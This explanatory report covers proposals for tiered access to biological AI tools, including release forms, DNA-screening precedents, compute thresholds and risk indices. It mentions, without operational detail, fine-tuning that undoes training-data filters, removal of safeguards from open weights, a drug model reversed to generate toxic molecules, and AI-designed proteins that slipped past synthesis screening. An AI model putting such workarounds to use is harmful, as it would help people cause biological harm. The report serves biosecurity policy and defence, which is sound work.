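# Proposed frameworks for tiered access to biological AI

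## Background: biological AI and the ways to limit access

Biological AI is artificial intelligence that scientists use to analyse, predict or design biological molecules and organisms. Researchers apply it to drugs, vaccines, agriculture and manufacturing. Some of these systems could also help a malicious person make a pathogen more dangerous. In response, biosecurity centres, policy institutes and academic groups have proposed tiered access schemes since 2023. These schemes, which specialists call managed access, keep most biological AI open to everyone but restrict the riskiest data, models or answers to users who meet stated criteria. Each tier is a level of access, with stricter conditions where the risk is higher.

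### Two kinds of system

A biological AI tool is a model trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, to make predictions or designs. (Some sources say "biological design tool" or "biological AI model".) The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Other tools compose new sequences. One of them, ESM3, generated a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*).

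A general-purpose model is a large language model, such as GPT or Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in any field, including biology. A student might ask one why the cells in a dish keep dying. Scientists have also built specialised systems on top of these models, such as CRISPR-GPT, which plans gene-editing experiments and writes the protocols. Junior researchers have successfully edited genes with its help.

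The boundary between general-purpose models and biological tools is becoming less clear, because general-purpose models can now work as agents that plan a task in steps and operate other software, including biological tools, to complete it. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which Claude designed protein binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target) on its own, and laboratory tests confirmed the designs. Yassif, in a February 2026 commentary for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, expects this convergence to make biological tools much easier for non-experts to use. If a scheme restricts only one kind of system, people may therefore be able to get around it by using the other.

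### One ability, two uses

Research or a tool is dual-use when it serves legitimate science and could also cause harm. These uses are hard to separate in vaccine work. As a virus spreads, it mutates, and some variants escape the antibodies people have from vaccination or earlier infection. Vaccine developers want to know in advance which mutations will do this. A tool called EVEscape ranks mutations by their potential to escape antibodies, before they become common. Someone who wanted a variant that defeats existing vaccines would want the same ranking. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) gives a similar example: a tool that estimates how deadly an emerging virus is, or how readily it spreads among humans, can guide a vaccine programme or the design of a harmful variant.

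In a demonstration from chemistry, researchers took a generative drug-discovery model that normally avoids toxic molecules and reversed that one objective. Within hours, the model generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, some known and some new.

A digital design is still far from a weapon. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with laboratory tests to confirm it. They also report a randomised study of 153 people, in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' performance on laboratory tasks that resemble steps in building a virus. But another study, which used eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, found that novices with AI help were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Models have improved since mid-2025, so the laboratory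 result may not hold for current ones. For now, AI's help is clearest in computer-based work, which is also the stage where access rules can take effect.

### Why a biological tool cannot refuse

Developers of general-purpose models can build safeguards into the service itself by training the model to decline dangerous requests and adding classifiers, which are separate programs that check questions and answers. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, a 2026 paper, lists several such measures, including Anthropic's real-time content classification and refusals by Meta's Muse Spark model, which Meta claimed in April 2026 declined 98% of bioweapons requests. Such measures can fail, but they can draw on the wording of a request, which often reveals what the user wants.

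A biological AI tool takes in a sequence or structure and returns another one, or a score. An amino acid sequence does not show whether the person who entered it is working on a vaccine, and the tool cannot assess intent or refuse a request. Chan and colleagues therefore conclude that developers have to rely on measures outside the model itself, such as filtering the training data, screening the outputs or restricting who gets access.

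Further training can partly undo the filtering of a model's training data. The training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans. Other researchers then trained the published model on 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify variants of SARS-CoV-2 that evade immunity. Many developers have taken no precautions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey that found safeguards of any form in only 3% of 375 biological AI tools.

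### Forms of release

A developer can release a model's code, training data and weights separately, and Carter and Butchello explain what each lets a recipient do. The code alone may be enough for a scientist to evaluate the method. With both the code and the training data, a competent user with enough computing power can build an equivalent model. The weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and together with the code they give a user the model's full capabilities immediately. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access to generative AI, from fully closed to fully open. Most of the debate about biological tools concerns three options: open weights, downloads that require an application, and access through an API.

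With open weights, anybody can download the model and run it on their own machines. Researchers can then adapt it to neglected problems, reproduce published results and keep their data private, but the developer permanently loses control of the model. A developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, limit the number of queries, cut off a user, update the safeguards or withdraw the model altogether. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that none of these controls apply to a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can remove the safeguards and pass the model on without the developer's knowledge. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the main remaining controls then lie with the platforms that distribute models and the businesses that deploy them.

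Download on application lets the developer choose who gets a copy of the model. One example is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of many kinds of biological molecule. Its code is public, but scientists who want the weights must fill in Google's *AlphaFold 3* request form. Google decides at its sole discretion and usually aims to reply within two or three business days. It allows only non-commercial use, and only of weights obtained directly from it. After the download, the developer has little beyond the agreement to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which the licence prohibited, as evidence that legal terms offer little practical security once weights are public. An agreement with a named laboratory should deter misuse better than a public licence does, but the copy is no easier to monitor or recall.

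An API, or application programming interface, lets users query a model on its host's computers without receiving the weights. The host keeps all the controls just described. Google DeepMind offers AlphaFold 3 both as a download and through a public website, which has a more limited choice of molecules. Carter and Butchello argue that hosting can widen access as well as restrict it, because users don't need powerful computers or the skill to install the model. Some APIs even let users fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own data, while the weights stay with the host. But scientists sometimes need the whole model to check a result or build on it, and Carter and Butchello want developers to accept such reasons for fuller access whenever possible. The host also has to pay for the computing and keep checking users for years, which is hard for an academic group with few resources and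 high staff turnover.

### Older models of controlled access

The life sciences have restricted access to hazardous or sensitive things for decades, and the AI proposals borrow from this experience. For example, laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, with stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. Harmless strains of bacteria belong at level 1, while work on the Ebola virus requires the sealed rooms and full-body protective suits of level 4, which most biologists never need.

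Controlled access to human genome data exists to protect the privacy of the people who gave samples. To get such data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a scientist and their institution submit a data access request, which an NIH committee reviews. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) prohibits scientists from sharing generative models that they have trained on its controlled human genome data. NIH described this as a temporary pause and explained that such models may memorise the data and leak them. Restricting pathogen data would likewise achieve little if anyone could download a model that had learned what the data contain.

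The closest precedent is customer screening by DNA synthesis companies, which make DNA to order from sequences that customers send in. After scientists built poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, private companies began to take their own precautions, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Voluntary federal guidance followed in 2010. Edward You, who represented the FBI in that work, recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that the drafters needed to find out what people were ordering and with what intent. They had more expertise on the sequences and did much less about intent. The same gap would be a problem for tiered access to AI, which depends heavily on judging users.

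DNA synthesis companies already use a form of tiered access. For a harmless sequence, good practice is to check that the customer belongs to an institution. An order that resembles part of a pathogen or toxin gets closer checks, often including signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer. A White House policy of 5 November 2026 makes part of this system compulsory in the United States. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which have to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) and verify their customers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) criticises it for not covering privately funded buyers.

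### What a framework can put into tiers

Proposals for tiered access to biological AI differ in what they sort into levels. Some start with training data, on the view that nobody can build a dangerous model without the right measurements. The most concerning are functional data, which link a biological sequence to what it does, such as how well a virus variant evades antibodies. Such a scheme focuses on new data because, as Yassif explains, removing pathogen data that are already public would probably fail and could harm research and public health. Most of the data for future models do not exist yet, so their producers can still decide who receives them. Biosecurity Data Levels, a scale from 0 to 4 similar to the biosafety levels, take this approach.

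Other proposals sort the tools into tiers. NTI's managed access framework, for example, assigns each biological AI tool a risk level that determines who may download the model and who may use it only through an API.

Access to a general-purpose model is most naturally tiered by the kind of answer it gives. The same model can explain to anyone how vaccines work and reserve detailed help with sensitive virology for approved users. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents carry out biological tasks, suggests blocking help with evading DNA-synthesis screening for all users, but offering tiered access to help with designing DNA fragments and programming laboratory robots.

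Checks on users can also be tiered. Banks must verify who their customers are and watch for suspicious transactions, a duty known as know-your-customer (KYC). In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose a three-tier version of KYC for biological AI, because they doubt that filters inside a model can recognise a dangerous design when nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do.

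Many frameworks combine these approaches, which matters because each has a different weakness. Restrictions on data cannot withdraw data that is already public, and limits on a chatbot's answers have no effect on a biological tool that anyone can download. User checks work only where someone controls access. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) therefore make separate recommendations for general-purpose models, biological data, biological tools and DNA synthesis.

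The proposals can be compared by what defines a tier, what each tier unlocks, who administers the scheme and who has adopted it. A tier may be defined by the pathogen involved, the ability of the model, the subject of a question or the standing of the user. It may unlock a complete set of weights or only a few supervised queries. The administrator may be a developer, which knows its model well but may know little about a foreign laboratory, or a university, which knows its own staff but may be unable to see what they type into the model. A published framework is not binding until a company writes it into its terms of use, a funder makes it a condition of grants, a journal requires it of authors or a government turns it into law.

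## The first proposals, 2023 to 2024

In 2023, governments were drafting AI rules mainly with large language models in mind. That November, researchers published a workshop paper on governing biological AI tools. Over the next 13 months, US biosecurity organisations sent proposals to government bodies, and NTI published a paper on safeguards. These papers and proposals all recommended limits on access to the riskiest tools but left most of the details open.

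### Why rules for language models fit badly

The workshop paper *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) gives four reasons why rules written for large language models are a poor fit for biological tools. One is that nobody had agreed which tools are dangerous. An earlier classification had sorted the tools by ability without saying which were of particular concern, and rules covering all of them would burden a lot of harmless science.

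Another reason is cost. Training a leading language model takes hundreds or thousands of advanced chips, so a government can track developers by watching the supply of chips and the largest computing clusters. GPT-4 reportedly cost about $63 million to train. Training RoseTTAFold, a popular open-source tool that predicts protein structures, took eight chips and four weeks. At 2023 cloud prices, that would have cost about $10,000, which many university laboratories could afford.

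Biological tools also come from academic groups and start-ups all over the world, whereas only a few companies could build a model like GPT-4. Regulators would struggle to find and check all these developers, and work could move to countries with looser rules. *Expanding Our Analysis of Biological AI Models*, a 2026 survey by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, the vast majority from universities. Companies were far more prominent among the 72 models that Epoch AI classed as notable, although these include the leading language models.

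Scientists expect one another to publish code and model weights so that others can reproduce their results, but anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Existing law did little to prevent this. US Commerce Department export controls exempt most software freely available online, and almost all open-source licences free the developer from liability for misuse.

### Twenty-five measures

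Moulange and colleagues responded with a menu of 25 numbered measures. These range from export controls and licences for training risky models to watermarks in AI-generated designs and funding for medical countermeasures. The researchers considered seven particularly promising, judging by how feasible they seemed and how much they might reduce risk:

| No. | Measure | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
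| 7 | Model evaluations for dangerous capabilities | Developers or outside testers check what harm a tool could help with |
| 12 | Vulnerability reporting | Users tell the developer about worrying behaviour or security flaws |
| 16 | Structured access | The developer keeps control of the tool and gives users access according to their role |
| 17 | Know your customer | The provider verifies who users are before serving them |
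| 18 | Nucleic acid synthesis screening | Companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences |
| 22 | Securing lab equipment | Makers and operators of DNA synthesisers and automated laboratories add security checks |
| 24 | Model-sharing infrastructure | Governments pay for secure hosting that developers can use |

Structured access matters most for tiered schemes. Moulange and colleagues define it as role-based access control, in which a system grants permissions according to a person's role. These permissions generally follow the principle of least privilege, a rule from computer security that each user should get only the access their task requires. For example, a biologist who needs the predicted shape of one protein would receive the prediction but not the model's weights.

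The usual way to control access is to host the model behind an API, which also lets the host act on identity checks. The proposals include publicly funded hosting for small academic groups that could not otherwise afford it. Moulange and colleagues called their proposals theoretical and wanted trials to test whether they would work.

Of the seven measures, DNA synthesis screening has advanced the most. A US executive order of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) told agencies that fund life sciences research to make screening a condition of funding, and the White House policy of November 2026 sets a similar condition. *Know Your Scientist* later described customer checks in more detail. Structured access and evaluations remain rare. In Epoch AI's survey, only 3.8% of models were available solely through an API, and 2.3% came with a report of any risk-related testing. Leading language models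 accounted for about two-thirds of those reports. The survey relied on published papers, so it would have missed precautions that developers did not describe.

### What Johns Hopkins asked of NIST

In early 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops technical standards, was preparing guidance on testing AI systems and asked the public for advice. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) replied in February on behalf of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a biosecurity research centre, in *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments*.

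They asked NIST to focus first on AI that could help someone bring back an extinct pandemic virus or create a new pandemic pathogen. They also asked it to develop tests of whether a system gives users dangerous sequences or methods that they could not easily get elsewhere, and to write guidelines on what to do when a test finds a dangerous ability, including how to limit access safely. They deliberately focused on pandemics rather than on agents such as anthrax, which can kill many people but does not spread efficiently from person to person.

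In December 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security made a more specific proposal in its *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations*, sent to the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST. It asked for guidelines that would stop developers from openly publishing the code, data or weights of models with capabilities of concern. These are abilities that could contribute to very large biological harm, such as designing virus variants that evade immunity. The guidelines would also cover models that others could easily modify to gain such abilities. Developers would offer all these models through managed access. The centre expected the vast majority of biological models to stay open.

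Applying such guidelines requires a way to identify the models they cover. The centre noted that developers often run the relevant tests already, because the same ability often makes a tool both useful and dangerous. For example, the public collection ProteinGym holds 217 sets of laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins. Developers use it to show how well their models perform, and the viral proteins in it could serve as a safety test. The centre advised against testing whether a model could design a more dangerous pathogen by asking it to do so, since the test itself might produce a new hazard.

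### The 10^23 FLOP threshold

The December response also discusses counting the computation used in training as a simpler way to pick out risky models. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The total for a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the running time and by the number of operations each chip performs per second. Eight chips ran for 28 days to train RoseTTAFold. At about 3.1 × 10^13 operations per second each and 62% utilisation, they performed around 3.7 × 10^20 operations.

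The threshold of 10^23 operations comes from the same executive order of October 2023, since revoked. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* quotes the order as applying this threshold to models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". For other models the threshold was 10^26, a thousand times higher. Developers of models above the threshold had to report their security measures and safety tests to the federal government, but the order did not require them to restrict who could use the models.

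Very few biological models exceeded the threshold. Epoch AI examined nearly a hundred and highlighted one that did, xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap that was trained with about 6 × 10^23 operations. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Training compute had been growing eight- to tenfold a year, so more models would soon have exceeded it. ESM3-large, a protein model released in 2024, used about 10^24 operations.

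The threshold missed two kinds of model. Small, specialised tools fell far below it; RoseTTAFold used about 1/270 of the operations needed to reach it. Models trained mostly on text could also fall outside it, even if they had learned a lot of biology. Galactica, a language model for science, was trained with more than 10^23 operations on data that included protein and gene databases, but most of that data was text. Epoch AI calculated that a developer could train a general-purpose model on all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences and still be subject only to the higher threshold.

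Both gaps exist because computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A small model trained on measurements of how a virus evades antibodies could be more dangerous than a huge one trained on plant proteins. The Johns Hopkins centre therefore wanted three triggers for closer scrutiny: the 10^23 threshold, a developer's own claim that a model has a capability of concern, and training on highly sensitive biological data. It also wanted the threshold revised regularly, since better chips and algorithms reduce the computation needed for the same result. Epoch AI's 2026 survey supports this caution, finding that the availability and quality of data seem to limit biological models more than computing power does.

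The US threshold lapsed with the order. The European Union's guidelines for general-purpose AI use the same number, but apply it mainly to models that generate language, or that generate images or video from text. Melissa Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, concludes that ESM3-large appears to fall outside the guidelines despite its size. She suggests that regulators could count protein sequences as a language.

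### The joint submission of April 2024

*Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the joint position of the Johns Hopkins centre, NTI, the Federation of American Scientists and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University. They addressed it to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises the US Congress.

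One of the first proposals was for a "tiered risk assessment" of AI tools for biology. Most tools would get a quick check, while those that make it cheaper or easier to build or enhance a pandemic pathogen would get a rigorous one. The tiers applied to models, not their users. NTI's later framework also begins by giving each tool a risk level.

The commission had suggested standards for publishing potentially harmful algorithms, but the four organisations thought a policy that relied heavily on decisions at publication would fail. By then, researchers have already shared the work among collaborators and computers, often without any security. Journals have also said they do not want to make such decisions. Hopkins and colleagues wanted the government to review risky projects before anyone funded or started them. They also urged funders, developers and distributors to reconsider open release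 for the few tools with the most dangerous abilities.

They recommended basing the rules for access to government supercomputers on the Five Safes, an existing set of headings for security rules: safe projects, people, settings, data and outputs. Unlike a single identity check, these headings cover what a person is doing and where, as well as who they are. The commission's later report also addressed data but, according to Hujber's account for the US non-profit SSTI, emphasised supply, asking Congress to authorise the Department of Energy to create a "Web of Biological Data".

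### NTI's plan for a framework and a platform

NTI interviewed more than 20 experts and held a workshop to find out which safeguards tool developers could use in practice. The resulting paper, *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, November 2024), considers safeguards inside the tool, such as filtered training data and automatic screening of designs. It also suggests attaching a signed digital record to each design, showing which tool made it and how, so that a DNA synthesis company could judge an unfamiliar order.

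Many of the experts doubted that filtering would work, and the evidence was mixed. When ESM3's developers compared versions trained with and without data on worrying viruses, the filtered version was worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but about as good on other proteins. In a study of OpenFold, an open-source version of AlphaFold 2, researchers left whole groups of protein shapes out of the training data, and the model still predicted them almost as well. Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, had the same weakness as its successor. Its developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi from the training data, but within weeks of the release another group had trained the model further on a virus that infects humans.

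Carter and colleagues concluded that managed access is needed to protect built-in safeguards, and proposed four pilot projects. NTI's partners would build a web platform for protein design tools, study how scientists use such tools, and write one framework for access to tools and another for access to newly generated data.

Academic groups rarely have money to maintain a tool after a project ends, so publishing everything is the safest way to keep it available. The platform was meant to solve this problem as a shared host that could take over long-term support. Scientists might also choose it for convenience. Most users of PathogenWatch, an open-source tool for analysing pathogen genomes, already preferred its website to installing the software. But withholding code could meet strong resistance. When *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in 2024 without the code, many scientists protested,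 and Google DeepMind promised to release the code and weights.

NTI's managed access framework for tools was published in 2026, and Biosecurity Data Levels now offer a scheme for data. The survey figures on API access suggest that shared hosting has progressed much less.

### Which users, which capabilities

None of these texts specifies which users should get which capabilities, although several come close. Moulange and colleagues proposed access by role but named no roles. They would let a provider restrict users with "potentially concerning attributes" without defining them. Pannu and colleagues wrote that vaccine developers and cell biologists should have advanced tools, possibly including dual-use ones, where the benefits to public health exceed the risks, but did not explain how to decide whether a particular laboratory qualifies. In December the Johns Hopkins centre mentioned "different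 safety tiers for data access" and identity checks ranging from simple registration to strict authentication, but did not define the tiers or match them to the checks.

The closest attempt is a pair of diagrams in NTI's 2024 paper. One shows a range of access, from full code, data and weights down to a limited API, beside a range of conditions, from registration to monitoring. The other divides people into four groups: a tool's original developers, other developers, users who need some access to the model and users who need only its results. The groups are based on technical need, not risk, so a vaccine researcher and someone who wants a vaccine-resistant virus could fall into the same group if both needed only the results. Carter and colleagues acknowledged that a developer who wanted to share a tool only with "legitimate" users would find little guidance on how to recognise them.

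## Ranking biological AI tools by how they could be misused

The early proposals did not settle who should have access to restricted tools or which tools to restrict. Two later efforts address the second question. Researchers at Johns Hopkins listed the capabilities that should cause concern. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, worked with RAND Europe, a policy research institute, to score individual tools.

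### The capabilities-of-concern list

The Johns Hopkins list draws on decades of debate about laboratory research. In the United States, "dual-use research of concern" means life sciences work that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, and federal rules name the experimental results that call for review. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) matched each of seven such results with AI capabilities that could help bring it about. The results include resistance to treatment and a wider host range (the species or tissues a pathogen can infect). They reasoned that the older lists were a good place to start because biological AI tools are meant to do on a computer what previously required slow laboratory work.

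Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, rebuilt the list around a broader policy that the US government issued in May 2024. The policy has two categories. Category 1 covers nine results, including greater virulence (disease severity) and a pathogen that standard tests cannot detect. Category 2 has four entries, all for pathogens that could cause a pandemic: greater transmissibility among humans, greater virulence, better evasion of immunity, and the recreation, use or transfer of such a pathogen, including an eradicated one. Some abilities appear in both categories. A tool that helped a cattle virus evade vaccines would fall into Category 1. If it did the same for a potential pandemic virus, it would also fall into Category 2.

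Pannu and colleagues want developers and governments to test for every capability on the list, starting with Category 2. As in their advice to NIST, they put pandemics first because pandemics spread from person to person and are hard to stop. Testing every model for every conceivable harm would also take enormous effort. They acknowledge that ordinary laboratory safety has different priorities and pays more attention to common accidents with limited consequences.

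Many biosecurity rules instead rely on lists of named pathogens. These lists are easy to follow, and Pannu and colleagues still consider them useful for controlling access to live organisms. But biotechnology increasingly uses parts of one organism to give another a new trait. A list of known pathogens cannot include one that nobody has made yet, and it may also give regulators false confidence.

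The capabilities list does not rank tools, and some of its entries are very broad, such as modelling how an epidemic would spread based on a pathogen's genome, which a public health agency would also want to do. By 2025, researchers had fully demonstrated only one of the listed AI capabilities, the design of virus variants that evade immunity. To place a model in a tier, a developer would still need a test suited to that type of model, a score above which the risk is unacceptable, and a safeguard to apply above that score. Pannu and colleagues left these to later work. Because a test can create a hazard, the US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which would measure an ability without making anything dangerous.

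The policy behind the list is also in doubt. A May 2025 US executive order directed officials to revise or replace that policy, and no new version had appeared when Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) wrote *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*.

### How the Global Risk Index scores tools

Toby Webster and colleagues published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools in September 2025. They defined categories, searched for tools, made a shortlist, surveyed the field, assessed each selected tool and calculated a composite score. Zakaria (2026), a member of the team, describes these six steps in the presentation *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*.

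The eight categories cover most of what biological AI tools do:

| Category | What the tools help scientists do |
|---|---|
| Viral vector design | Adapt viruses to carry gene therapies into cells |
| Protein engineering | Design or improve proteins, such as enzymes and antibodies |
| Small biomolecule design | Find small molecules that could become drugs |
| Genetic modification and genome design | Plan gene edits or compose longer stretches of DNA |
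| Pathogen property prediction | Estimate a pathogen's traits, such as how well it evades antibodies |
| Host–pathogen interaction prediction | Predict how a pathogen affects the organism it infects |
| Immune system modelling and vaccine design | Predict immune responses and choose vaccine targets |
| Experimental design, simulation and automation | Plan experiments, simulate them or run them with robots |

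The team found 890 tools in the scientific literature, 196 through experts and 45 through targeted searches. These add up to 1,131 tools from 76 countries, although Chan and colleagues give the total as 1,107. The team picked 367 that might have frontier capabilities, meaning they were among the most advanced of their kind, and then chose 57 for detailed assessment. They chose the 57 to cover a range of tasks, model designs and misuse-relevant capabilities, so these are not a random sample or the 57 most dangerous tools.

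To survey the field, the team looked at when and where tools had appeared and how they might change. They also mapped the tools onto a "risk chain", the series of steps someone would have to complete to cause harm. They then rated each of the 57 tools on its capabilities relevant to misuse and on its maturity and availability. The capability criteria differ between categories of tool. According to Hanke and colleagues, the ratings run from "very low" to "critical" and depend partly on which properties of a pathogen a tool could alter.

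The composite score puts each tool at one of three action levels. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, a project page, lists 13 tools as Red, the level of highest concern, and 15 as Amber, which calls for a case-by-case follow-up assessment. The other 29, just over half, needed no immediate action. These levels show which tools need further examination, but they do not determine who may use a tool. NTI's managed access framework links risk levels to access. Two of the index's authors gave Carter and Butchello feedback on that framework.

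### What the index found

Several of the Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Protein engineering had the most items for immediate action of any category, according to *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, 2026).

Eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source. Of all 57 tools, 47 had at least one open component. Chan and colleagues also report that the analysis found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and how accessible it was. Developers of the riskier tools were apparently no more cautious about releasing them than other developers.

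The figure for Red tools should be interpreted carefully because availability is part of the score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the group's high misuse potential to both dangerous capabilities and accessibility. An equally capable tool that its developer kept private could score lower, so some of the group's openness may result from how the team defined it. This also makes the composite score a poor basis for access tiers. If a developer moved a Red tool behind an API, its score might fall, and the tool could then be classed as safe to release under a scheme that relied on that score. The capability rating alone would be a better basis for the tiers.

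The 23% Red share also applies only to the selected frontier tools. Hanke and colleagues cite the index as evidence that most biological AI tools pose no substantial risk, which fits the Johns Hopkins centre's view that the vast majority should stay open.

Any such ranking goes out of date quickly. Almost as many tools appeared in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined, and most of the 57 finalists were less than 18 months old when the team did its research. RAND is therefore developing the Risk Index Observatory, a platform that will assess new tools. Automated web searches would eventually find them, and a specialised language model would process their technical descriptions and help choose which ones experts should review. The public will see summaries, while trusted government users will get detailed assessments.

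RAND also plans a calculator for developers, who would enter a model's characteristics and how they intend to release it, then receive an estimate of the risk and suggestions for voluntary safeguards. RAND does not intend the result to serve as a safety certificate.

### Scoring the change to a virus

In February 2026, RAND published another scoring method, which rates possible changes to a virus rather than individual tools. It covers changes to host range, genome replication, evasion of immunity or medical countermeasures, stability in the environment, and transmission. ThinkTankWeekly's *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design* (2026), a summary of RAND's report, describes two axes: how severe the consequences of a change could be, and how much technical ability a person would need to make it. Assessors can then estimate how far AI lowers the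 ability required, particularly for less skilled people.

An assessment that starts from the task can account for the user's skill. An experienced virologist might gain little from a tool that makes a difficult task feasible for someone with modest training. It can also account for a general-purpose model and a biological tool being used together, which a score for either one could miss. But it covers less than the Johns Hopkins list, which also includes toxins and the design of sequences that evade DNA synthesis screening. RAND proposes using the scores to set regulatory red lines and conditions for federal funding.

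### Expert judgement and its limits

The index and RAND's scoring method depend heavily on expert judgement. Zakaria presents the index as a way to choose tools for further assessment, and its recommendations include urgent evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get harmful results) of the priority tools. A Red rating is therefore a reason to test a tool and does not prove that an attacker could use it successfully.

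Laboratory tests can considerably change how dangerous an AI tool appears. Microsoft researchers found that AI-designed protein variants could get past the screening software of DNA synthesis companies, which Zakaria lists as a recent leap in capability. But Hanke and colleagues report that researchers also showed that a patch could improve the software and that the variants were not active enough in laboratory tests. An assessment based only on the computer results would have overstated the immediate danger.

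Researchers also disagree about the underlying risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a literature review, found many studies speculative or methodologically weak and concluded that the biological AI tools then available posed no immediate risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) cites others who think AI tools are highly likely to help people develop biological or chemical weapons. Chan and colleagues describe a later advance, in which scientists used the Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses do not infect humans, and the designs started from a small, well-known virus, so the experiment does not show how soon such models could design a human pathogen.

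Experts who agree about the general risk may still rate the same tool differently. Hanke and colleagues point out that people apply phrases such as "reasonably anticipated" inconsistently. They recommend standard criteria with worked examples, at least two independent reviewers for each case, and an anonymised register of decisions. The register would let researchers measure how often reviewers agree and tighten the criteria where they disagree.

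Outsiders cannot easily check the index's ratings, because it does not name the finalist tools that the team assessed. Manlangit and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate choice to avoid giving malicious users a list of tools to seek out. The choice is reasonable, but it means that a university or hosting platform cannot look up a tool's rating. To study the rules that apply to risky protein engineering tools, Manlangit and colleagues had to build a substitute list from Epoch AI's data. That list left out ESM3, which was classed as general-purpose in the data, and ProteinMPNN, an influential protein design tool that was missing from the data. RAND's plan to give trusted governments the detailed assessments would solve the problem for officials, but not for the developers and institutions that usually decide on access.

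A tool that scores low because few people know how to run it may also need a higher rating once another system can operate it, even if the tool itself hasn't changed. Zakaria warns that technical complexity doesn't guarantee safety once a general-purpose model can plan the work and run the tool. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, concentrates on tools that contribute to biological design and engineering, especially when AI agents use them, and gives less attention to many defensive and analytic tools.

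None of the three methods weighs benefits against risks, so the value of immune-escape predictions to vaccine developers, for example, does not count in a tool's favour. Zakaria recommends adding cost–benefit analysis to future assessments. Hanke and colleagues suggest asking developers to name a specific public health use, say when it might bring results, and consider whether a less risky method could achieve the same thing.

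### When a risky tool is already public

Access tiers come too late for the eight Red tools that were fully open source, because other people already have copies. Safeguards are also rare. According to Hanke and colleagues, Epoch AI's survey found them in fewer than 1.5% of models.

The index recommends urgent testing of these tools, investment in technical safeguards and oversight, regular reassessment and international coordination. It does not propose recalling the tools. Testing a public tool is still worthwhile because it shows governments what malicious users may already be able to do and which defences, such as DNA synthesis screening, need strengthening.

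Their first key recommendation concerns tools that do not exist yet. They want developers and funders to apply the index's criteria before they fund or build a new tool. Hanke and colleagues have developed this idea into a five-part review:

1. A trigger decides whether the planned model needs a review.
2. Reviewers assess its risks.
3. They assess its benefits.
4. They combine the two assessments.
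5. They recommend safeguards in proportion to the result.

A model would trigger the review if its developer can reasonably expect it to have a capability of concern or if its training data fall into Biosecurity Data Levels 1 to 4.

Early review is more practical for biological tools, which scientists often build for a particular purpose, than for general-purpose models. Researchers built EVEscape to predict which viral mutations evade immunity, so a reviewer could have identified the concern before training began. Early review works less well for broad models such as Evo 2, whose abilities are harder to foresee. Webster and colleagues wrote their criteria for finished tools, and nobody has yet established how well those criteria work for tools that are still being planned.

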